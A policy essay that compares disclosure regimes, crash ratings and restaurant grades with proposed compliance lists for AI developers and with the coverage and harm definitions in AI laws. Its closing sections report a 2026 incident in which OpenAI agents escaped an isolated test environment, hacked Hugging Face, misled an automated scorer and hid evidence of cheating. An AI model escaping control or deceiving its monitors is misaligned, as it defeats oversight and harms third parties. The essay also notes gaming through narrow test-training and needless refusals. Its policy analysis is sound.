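The duty achieved its stated aim of reducing the difference between two numbers, but a firm can do that by raising the lower number or lowering the higher one. AI safety terms can have the same weakness. If a list scores developers on the share of their safety promises that they keep, a developer can improve its score by promising less. The publisher could prevent this by also recording how many promises each developer has made and whether it has withdrawn any.

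Readers of the government website would barely have noticed the improvement, because the typical published gap in median pay stayed at 12 or 13% throughout. The published figures don't show what would have happened without the duty or how firms just below the threshold were doing. In the first two years, some firms also reported their bonus gap in pounds when the form asked for a percentage.

Other research is less encouraging. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (2021) reports that between the first and second years of reporting, the gap narrowed by just 0.41 percentage points in firms with 250 to 499 employees and did not narrow in larger firms. The change was concentrated in firms with relatively few women, where hiring a few more into well-paid jobs could shift the figure.

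The two results conflict less than they seem to. The smaller estimate measures only the change between two reports, so it misses anything firms did before publishing the first. The larger estimate comes entirely from firms near the threshold, so it is no evidence about companies with thousands of employees. Neither study shows that the duty changed the behaviour of big companies.

It is also unclear how much publicity contributed. Firms with larger pay gaps did worse in reputation surveys, and firms that had spent more on advertising reduced their gaps more, but Blundell and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. They also cite research on Austria and Denmark, where employers share pay figures only inside the firm. The pay gap didn't change in Austria, but in Denmark men's pay growth slowed much as it did in Britain.

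Almost every firm required to publish its gender pay gap did so. The law sets no penalty for having a large gap, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission can seek court orders and unlimited fines against firms that don't report. By 2020 the authorities considered that every firm required to report had complied, even if some were late.

### Reporting duties that many organisations ignored

Clinical trial reporting shows that the threat of fines isn't enough if the regulator rarely imposes them. Under a 2007 US law, organisations that run certain trials of drugs and medical devices must post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date. Missing results matter because doctors who see only the successful trials will think a treatment works better than it does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine an organisation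 up to $10,000 a day for missing results, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford measured compliance in a 2020 *Lancet* study. Of 4,209 trials that were due to report, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Their group also runs a public tracker that names the sponsor of each overdue trial and adds up the fines the government could have collected. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, a few months after the tracker started. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether compliance would have been worse without the tracker.

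The FDA did little for years. By April 2026 it had sent only 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026) reports that the agency has now contacted more than 2,200 companies and researchers with overdue results. The FDA (2026) described these messages, sent on 30 March, as an extra chance to comply before it considered regulatory action. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the agency had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very likely had to report them. The *Lancet* study found 36% missing, but the two counts used different methods, so the lower figure may not reflect a real improvement.

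Trackers can mislead readers about who is breaking the law. In October 2020, 30 British universities had 1,468 completed trials without results on the American website, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Only four of those trials violated US law as the tracker then interpreted it. The other 1,464 fell short of the World Health Organization's non-binding guidance on good practice. A headline about 1,468 missing results would have been accurate, but many readers would have taken it as an accusation of lawbreaking. The count of four was probably too low, because a court had extended the reporting duty to older trials that February and the tracker's data didn't yet reflect the ruling.

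Modern slavery laws have had similar problems. The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they are doing to keep forced labour out of their operations and supply chains. A business can comply by stating that it has done nothing. The government can ask a court to order a business to publish a statement, but an independent review led by Frank Field found in 2019 that about 40% of the businesses covered were apparently not complying at all.

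Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 explicitly allows the responsible minister to name companies that break it. The minister must first give the company at least 28 days to explain itself or fix the problem. If the company does neither, the minister can publish its identity and the reasons. Apparently no minister had used this power by 2023, when John McMillan completed a review of the Act's first three years, so a company could reasonably have expected not to be named.

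### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

The clearest successes relied on evidence that someone other than the company had gathered. OSHA and the mine-safety agency sent inspectors, and the British pay study used official pay records instead of the firms' own published figures. AI developers mostly describe their own safety work, and few outsiders can check it. Their situation is more like that of the toxics inventory, where it was hard to tell reported progress from real progress. This problem is smaller for terms that outsiders can verify, such as whether a developer has published a framework or let an independent group test a model before release.

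Readers also had some power over the companies. AI researchers are hard to replace, so they may be able to use bad publicity much as unionised workers did, even without a union. Investors have less power. The mining result came from SEC-registered companies, whose shares funds could sell quickly, whereas a privately held developer has no public share price to fall. Its backers can still refuse to join the next funding round, but the list may play only a small part in that decision.

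The remedies were affordable. A factory can install a guard rail, and the mines appear to have given up only a little output. Some AI safety terms are also affordable, such as publishing a missing document, which costs a developer almost nothing. Delaying a model while rivals release theirs could cost far more. For some dangers nobody yet knows the remedy, so naming a developer can't get it to adopt one.

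The small number of developers causes a different problem. Most of the benefit that Johnson measured came from the many workplaces that read about someone else's fine. If a safety body names one of five frontier developers, it can influence only four others. All four will certainly hear about it, which wasn't true of every factory near a fined one, but the total effect still depends heavily on whether the named developer improves. Johnson's evidence is weakest on that point, and being named seems to have had little effect on Slovenia's tax debtors.

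Having few developers to oversee makes it easier to stop them from ignoring the list altogether. The FDA has thousands of overdue trials to pursue, while New York's DIGIT oversees so few large developers that it could contact each one individually. DIGIT's daily fine for not filing is only a tenth of the FDA's maximum, and British employers published their pay gaps under a regulator that could seek much larger penalties. DIGIT should therefore act on the first missing statement, before developers conclude that it won't.

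## What product safety ratings changed

Corporate reporting changed behaviour most clearly when outsiders gathered the evidence. Product raters can go further by testing the product itself, often without the manufacturer's help. A crash-test organisation can buy a car from a dealer, crash it and publish the result.

### How a crash-test programme works

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) began in 1996. It runs each car model through a published set of crash tests and converts the results into a star rating. In the original side test, a barrier on a trolley hit the driver's door of a stationary car at 30 mph, according to The AA, a British motoring organisation. A car could earn up to 18 points in this test and 16 in a frontal crash, according to *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002). The boundaries between stars were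 at 8, 16, 24 and 32 points, so a car with 20 points got three stars.

A car that only meets the legal requirements for sale gets no stars from Euro NCAP, according to SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute. Manufacturers therefore earn stars by doing more than the law demands, whereas a compliance list shows whether a developer has met a minimum. Euro NCAP compares cars only within a class, so a buyer can't use the stars to choose between a small hatchback and a large family car.

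Raters occasionally have to make their tests harder, because a rating that almost every car earns doesn't help anyone choose. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by car insurers, did this with its side test. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs in the tougher version got the top rating of "good", according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*. Nine got "acceptable", eight "marginal" and two "poor". A tougher test can lower the rating of an unchanged car, so the rater has to show which version of the test each rating comes from. When the publisher of a compliance list tightens a term, it will also need to show which version of the terms each result is based on.

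### The makers' objections to Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, for seven superminis (small hatchbacks). The Ford Fiesta did best, with three stars out of four. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped selling it a few months later. The car was already an old design, so the rating may only have led Rover to drop it sooner.

Manufacturers attacked the tests, claiming that no car could ever get four stars. They also said they would have to build cars like battering rams to pass, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Five months later, the Volvo S40 was the only one of 13 family cars to get four stars (Euro NCAP, 1997).

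The S40 disproved the manufacturers' claim, but it is poor evidence that ratings make cars safer. Five months is far too short to design a car, so Volvo must have settled most of the structure before it saw any results. The later record is more persuasive. The European Commission reports that the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars in June 2001. Critics then suggested that five stars was too much to ask of a supermini, but the Renault Modus earned five in November 2004. Manufacturers increasingly made five stars the goal for all their new models. New laws and cheaper technology may also have been making cars safer, but manufacturers wouldn't have designed for five stars unless they thought the rating mattered.

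The first cars tested protected pedestrians less well than drivers. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* reports that none of these cars scored more than two stars for pedestrian protection. Pedestrians don't choose the cars that hit them, so manufacturers had little commercial reason to protect them. Similarly, AI customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

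### Whether the stars predicted injuries

Lie and Tingvall compared the star ratings with Swedish police reports of two-car crashes from January 1994 to March 2000. Their data included 1,779 cases in which a driver died or was severely injured.

Some models have more violent crashes than others, so a simple count of injuries would mislead. Lie and Tingvall instead compared the drivers of the two cars in each crash. For each star level, they counted the crashes that killed or severely injured the driver of the rated car, and divided by the number that did the same to the other driver. Drivers of four-star cars were killed or severely injured in 31 crashes and the other drivers in 48, a ratio of 0.65. The driver of a heavier car is safer regardless of its rating, by about 7% for every 100 kg, so Lie and Tingvall also calculated the ratios with the effect of weight removed.

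| Euro NCAP rating | Cases with a severe or fatal injury | Injury ratio | Injury ratio without the effect of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

They concluded that cars with three or four stars carried about 30% less risk of severe or fatal injury than two-star or unrated cars. Part of that advantage seems to have come from weight, since the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than the two-star cars. The adjusted figures in the last column show an advantage of 16% to 29%, depending on which groups one compares. A straight line through those figures gives a 12% fall in risk per star.

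Star ratings had no clear link to minor injuries, and few cases involved four-star cars. Lie and Tingvall warned that their result applied to groups of cars and might not hold for a particular model. A manufacturer that takes safety seriously will tend to do well in any sensible test, so high ratings may partly reflect careful manufacturers. Lie and Tingvall added that a car designed entirely for the test could still perform badly on the road, and they wanted researchers to keep checking crash records for such cars.

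### Designing to the test

In 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier with only a quarter of its width, as when a front corner strikes a tree, a pole or another car. Such crashes are dangerous because the impact misses the car's main front structure. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side because many cars carry only a driver.

By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). IIHS then crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings at 40 mph on the passenger's side. It also compared how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the cabin on each side.

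| Small SUV | Passenger-side result | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Similar |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
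| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion |

The structures of three of the seven therefore held up about equally well on both sides. In the other four, the manufacturer had apparently strengthened mainly the side that IIHS tested. The RAV4's door opened in the crash, and the pillar holding the Rogue's door tore off. After removing the bumper covers, engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue were each built differently on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, so only a second test could reveal their weakness.

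It would be unfair to call this cheating, because IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and drivers did gain protection. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and someone choosing a car by its good rating would not have known that the passenger's side might be much weaker.

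IIHS also ran its older frontal test, which strikes 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. IIHS wasn't surprised, because testers in countries that drive on the left crash that side of the car, and manufacturers design many models for the world market. But nobody else was running the small-overlap test. This is a reason for several safety bodies to test AI models in different ways, even if they share one definition of each safety term.

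IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating there for its top award for 2018. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests got a good rating on that side, according to the trade magazine FenderBender (2018). These may not have been the seven models tested earlier, so this isn't a true before-and-after comparison. Even so, manufacturers could evidently protect both sides once an award depended on it.

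### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years and scored them out of 100, but it kept the scores private and didn't fine restaurants for violations. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. In January 1998 the county began giving each restaurant a card showing its letter grade, with an A for 90 or more. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card in the window.

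Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Using confidential tax records for individual restaurants, they also found that changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue before the cards. They reported in the magazine Choices that, with the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

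The higher scores alone didn't show that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors might have become more lenient. After the cards were introduced, far more restaurants scored exactly 90 and far fewer scored 89, which suggests that inspectors were raising borderline restaurants to an A. But lenient scoring couldn't have reduced hospital admissions, so Jin and Leslie took the fall in admissions as evidence that hygiene had improved.

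Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study. Officials or commentators cited the hospital figure in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader could identify in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil relied entirely on the Los Angeles evidence when they presented restaurant grading as a model disclosure policy.

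Ho and colleagues found a problem with Jin and Leslie's study, which used hospital records from 1995 to 1999, while designing a trial of restaurant grades for Seattle. They obtained records from 1983 to 2009, which showed a sharp peak in illness in Southern California around 1994. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck the region, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch, and egg producers had responded with testing and vaccination. Illness was already falling when the grade cards appeared. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

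As a check, Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other counties of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998, though none had. The method still produced a fall of 24 to 27% in admissions, the same range they got for Los Angeles.

They also found a flaw in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, and their model assumed that outside Los Angeles these illnesses followed the same trend as food poisoning, but food poisoning was falling while the other illnesses were rising. Correcting this flaw shrinks the effect, though some of it remains when Los Angeles is compared with the whole of California. The effect disappears when Los Angeles is compared only with the rest of Southern California, or when the count includes campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning.

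Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grade cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Such spillovers are possible, but the outbreak is a much simpler explanation. It would be odd for grade cards in Los Angeles to help Orange County more than Los Angeles, and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of spillovers.

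The cards may still have had some effect on health. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, and outbreaks make that number vary widely. Ho and colleagues' corrected estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error is wide enough to include a reduction of, say, 10%.

The revenue result holds up best. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it, and it shows that customers responded to a clear grade that they saw when choosing where to eat. Scores did rise, but without the hospital figure it is harder to tell whether restaurants became cleaner or inspectors became more lenient, because that figure was the study's most direct evidence against leniency. The publisher of an AI list could face the same problem, with more developers passing each year and customers rewarding them for it, but nobody knowing whether the models have become safer.

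Jin and Leslie's study also provides evidence on unravelling. In cities that had not yet made display compulsory, restaurants got a card but could keep it out of the window. The effect on hygiene scores was nearly as large there as in cities where display was compulsory, as the theory predicts. But many owners probably expected display to become compulsory soon, as it did in most cities within a year, so they had a reason to improve anyway.

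### Report cards for heart surgery

In the 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how patients fared after heart bypass operations. The report cards measure what patients care about, which seems to make them better than hygiene scores, but a hospital can improve its results either by operating better or by operating on healthier people.

In *Is more information better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the records of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They found that after the report cards, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and used less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. They also found some benefit from better matching between patients and hospitals, but on balance the report cards led to more use of medical resources and worse health, particularly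 for sicker patients. They concluded that, at least in the short run, the policy had done more harm than good.

Surgeons can be strongly tempted to improve their published death rates by turning away the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying and 10 who each have a 20% risk. On average, 3.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the 10 sickest, the published death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%, although the surgeon is no more skilful. If those 10 would each face a 30% risk without the operation, on average three of them will die instead of two.

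A publisher can adjust the figures for how ill the patients are, but only as far as the medical records allow, and a surgeon who has examined the patient may know more. AI developers could likewise exploit what a publisher doesn't measure. If a list counted only the dangerous medical answers that each model gave, a developer could improve its position by making the model refuse all medical questions, including harmless ones from people with no doctor to ask. The publisher would need to record unnecessary refusals too.

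### The EU Air Safety List

A bad rating harms a carmaker or a restaurant only if customers react to it. The EU Air Safety List affects airlines directly, because the European Commission bans those on it from EU airspace or restricts what they may fly there. The list dates from 2006, and the Commission published its 48th update in June 2026.

The EU air safety update banned 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Of these, 126 are from 16 countries whose safety oversight the Commission considers inadequate. Another 22 are from Russia, and the Commission banned the remaining six for their own safety failings. Two more airlines, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, may fly to the EU only with particular types of aircraft. The total was still 154 in November, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines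 Banned From EU Skies* (2026).

Few passengers consult the list. In a survey the Commission published with the June update, half of Europeans knew the list existed but only 12% checked it before flying, according to WAM's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Only 8% said they would book with a listed airline. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but this matters less than it would for a restaurant grade, because passengers can't fly to the EU on a banned airline even if they have never heard of the list. Whether they would avoid a listed airline matters mainly for flights outside the EU, where the ban doesn't apply.

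Most of the banned airlines are on the list because of where they are based. When the Commission added Tanzania in June 2025, it banned every airline that the Tanzanian authorities certify, whatever the airline's own record. Banning a whole country's airlines saves the Commission from assessing each one, but it may punish a safe airline for its government's failings. The Commission can make exceptions, and it has made two for Angola. It can also ban a single airline, as it did with Air Express Algeria, the only Algerian carrier on the list.

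Kyrgyzstan's airlines stayed on the list for twenty years, until the Commission removed them in June 2026. The Commission says that countries often improve their oversight to avoid a listing. This is plausible but hard to check, because countries that improve in time never appear on the list. Some banned airlines can keep serving European routes by leasing an aircraft and its crew from an approved operator.

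A government could give an AI list similar force through its purchasing rules, or by barring models from the market if their developers fail a term. A false accusation would then do far more damage, so the publisher would need stronger evidence than a star rating requires. The publisher would also have to tell each listed developer exactly how to get off the list.

### How AI differs from cars and kitchens

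An AI rater can test released models without the developer's help. Anyone can pay to use one, much as anyone can buy a car, and some can be downloaded. A car stays as it was when the rater bought it, and a downloaded model is similar. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can alter it the day after the test, and might recognise the rater's account during the test. Many safety terms also concern things that nobody outside the company can buy, such as an unreleased model or proof that staff followed the company's safety framework.

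AI raters will find it harder to keep a test stable. IIHS can tell manufacturers exactly how it will crash a car because they have to strengthen a real car to pass, and even the RAV4 protected its driver. A developer that knows the exact questions in a safety test may be able to train its model to handle those questions and hardly any others, which could be a far narrower improvement than strengthening one side of a car. An AI rater should therefore publish its method and pass mark but keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. This will make it harder for a developer to check a result that it thinks is wrong.

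AI safety ratings mainly lack a measured link between scores and harm. Lie and Tingvall could test Euro NCAP's stars because the Swedish police had recorded each car's model and each driver's injuries. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and nobody should want to wait for enough of them to compile one. Researchers might be able to measure the link for more common harms, such as leaks of customers' data, if incident reports included the model's name and version. Outsiders won't be able to use New York's reports for this because they are confidential.

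Euro NCAP had published stars for five years before Lie and Tingvall's study appeared, so an AI rater needn't wait for such evidence to start. But Euro NCAP's score was meant to show how far a manufacturer had adopted the best known safety practice, not to predict crash outcomes. An AI rater can make the same limited claim about a developer that passes, without yet claiming that the developer's models will do less harm.

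## Deciding which developers are covered and what counts as a risk

The publisher of a list of AI developers must decide which developers the list covers and what words such as "catastrophic" and "incident" mean. American and European lawmakers have settled both matters differently. By comparison, crash testers rarely have to argue about what counts as a car, and the Swedish police already had a category for severe injuries when researchers compared police records with Euro NCAP's star ratings.

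### Where the laws draw the line

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before New York's. It uses the same two thresholds, 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The operations count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts an existing model).

Computing power is a convenient measure for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. But the measure is crude because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computing. The models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year.

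The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue to the European Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or the number of businesses using it. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and sold in Europe would belong on that list, although its developer would have no obligations under the Californian and New York laws.

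As first passed, New York's RAISE Act applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training a frontier model, McKay reported in *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. The 2026 amendment replaced that spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A revenue test spares young companies some paperwork, but a company's income is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. California's legislature conceded this in SB 53's opening findings, warning that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

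### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies offer their products in California, New York and the EU. BigLab has revenue of $20 billion and trained its model with 5 × 10^26 operations. OpenCo has revenue of $40 million. It spent $200 million of its investors' money on a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, and it published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run or alter it. BuildCo has revenue of $2 billion. It fine-tuned OpenCo's model using 10^24 operations and sells the result to hospitals.

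| Developer | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigLab | Large frontier developer, but the state publishes no list | Large frontier developer, on the register | Its model belongs on the Commission's list |
| OpenCo | Frontier developer with lighter duties, no list | Frontier developer with lighter duties, not on the register | Its model belongs on the Commission's list |
| BuildCo | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered as a model developer |

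OpenCo is the worrying case because it can't recall its model, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. It still has the duties of any frontier developer in both states, but it doesn't have to write a frontier AI framework. The penalty clauses in both laws mention only large frontier developers, so OpenCo could neglect even its lighter duties without risking those fines. New York's original test would have treated it as a fully covered developer because it spent $200 million on training. The EU's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk.

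Both states add affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, so OpenCo would count as large if a company earning $600 million a year bought it, even if its model didn't change.

Whether BuildCo is covered depends on how much training it does. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is less clear whether fine-tuning makes a company a frontier developer, because the count of operations includes the original training run. But both states define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and BuildCo used only 1% of the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes a model's new provider if it modifies the model using more than a third of the original computing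 power, and BuildCo used one three-hundredth. If BuildCo instead used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it would exceed both thresholds and have to register in New York.

A hospital that looks up BuildCo will therefore find nothing, though BuildCo's fine-tuning may have made the model unsafe. A publisher could ask companies like BuildCo which model they build on, so that the hospital can at least look up OpenCo.

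### Boundaries that outsiders can check

Outsiders would find real companies harder to sort than the invented ones. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, found that on 26 January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI was publicly known to be a large one. Other developers might have passed both thresholds by then without publishing the numbers. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

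SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. These two aims can conflict. A developer can predict how much computing power it will use but may keep the figure secret. Anyone can test what a released model can do, but nobody can be sure of its abilities before training.

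A legal duty needs a predictable boundary, because it would be unfair to fine a company for a status it couldn't foresee. A private rater imposes no fines, so it can choose a boundary that is easier to check. It might cover every developer whose best released model does at least as well on published tests as the leading models did a year earlier. That rule would include OpenCo and wouldn't go out of date as training methods improve, but it would miss a developer that doesn't release its best models.

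### Terms for serious harm

Once the publisher has decided which developers to judge, it needs to define what they are supposed to prevent. The terms in the main laws and promises set very different thresholds for harm, even though they sound almost interchangeable.

| Term | Where it applies | How much harm | From what causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
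| Critical harm | The RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | The same kinds of weapon; criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention |
| Systemic risk | EU AI Act | No number; a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | The capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Serious incident | EU AI Act | One death or serious harm to one person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to the harm, even indirectly |
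| Severe risks | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit | No number; each company sets the level it would consider intolerable | Each company decides |

A disaster with exactly 50 victims and less than $1 billion in damage would fall below every American threshold in the table. With 51 victims it would count under the current state laws, and with 100 it would also have counted under New York's original version. In the EU, a single death can be a serious incident.

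Summaries of these definitions often omit part of them. McKay gave New York's original threshold as 100 deaths, whereas the *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes it as 100 people killed or seriously injured, which is much easier to reach. Publishers of a list should link to the legal text rather than paraphrase a threshold from memory or press reports.

The list of causes excludes some very large harms. LawAI notes that a cyberattack a model carries out on a person's instructions isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however much damage it does. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so if a model contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate events months apart, each event might fall below the threshold. Neither state counts a fall in share value as property damage, even in a market crash.

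The Seoul term lets each company set its own intolerable level. A company that sets it at 1,000 deaths and another that sets it at ten can both keep the same promise, and a signatory list that ticks both names would hide the difference. The table also mixes risks, which might happen, with incidents, which already have. A developer may manage a risk badly without having an incident, or manage it well and still have one, so a list needs separate columns for risks and incidents.

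### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in a computing environment it meant to isolate from the internet. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped that environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that the agents obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories, and that an unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion.

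Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the attack was a "critical safety incident", the kind of event that frontier developers must report. They found that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically. Only California's law was in force, but the answer will matter in New York from January. An event qualifies if it meets any one of the definition's four criteria.

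Three of them require actual harm, and the answer for those is fairly clear. One covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Nobody has reported an injury, and the items OpenAI listed don't include any model's weights.

Another covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes true. The attack matched two of the listed causes, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the agents had evaded OpenAI's control. But it injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, so it fell far short of the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion.

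The loss-of-control alternative also requires death or bodily injury. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's later complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. A list of losses of control could show more than 80 for OpenAI, but a list of critical safety incidents under this alternative would show none unless someone was killed or injured.

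### The deception clause

The remaining alternative requires no injury. It applies only when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The model must also have exceeded the computing threshold, and outsiders can only assume that it did.

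When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The next month, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI, partly answered this question. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to mislead the automated scorer marking their test and to disguise evidence of cheating, but "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

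Misleading a company's software should probably count as deceiving the company. An employee who fools an automated expenses system has deceived the employer even if no manager sees the claim. OpenAI could answer that the scorer marks a test and is not one of its safety controls. It could add that the agents got out mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception. The clause requires the deception to be the means of subverting controls or monitoring, so a court would have to decide whether the scorer and the agents' records count as monitoring.

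Commentators disagree about whether SB 53's exception for evaluations applies to OpenAI's. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking on set tasks, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words better, because the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. On KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a test.

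Arnold and Llerena say the last part of the clause, on increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in AI capabilities raise the potential consequences somewhat, and that this attack was far from causing mass injury. But about 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, and OpenAI itself described their abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". The statute doesn't give a baseline for the increase. The attack may have raised the estimated risk a good deal compared with what experts expected, but the increase is very small if judged by the damage it did.

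California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, decided that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators about the decision on 10 August, according to Mission Local. That was more than two weeks before the investigators published their findings on deception. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

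The state has since sued OpenAI over the same attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which sounds much like the deception clause. No court has ruled on that allegation. The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

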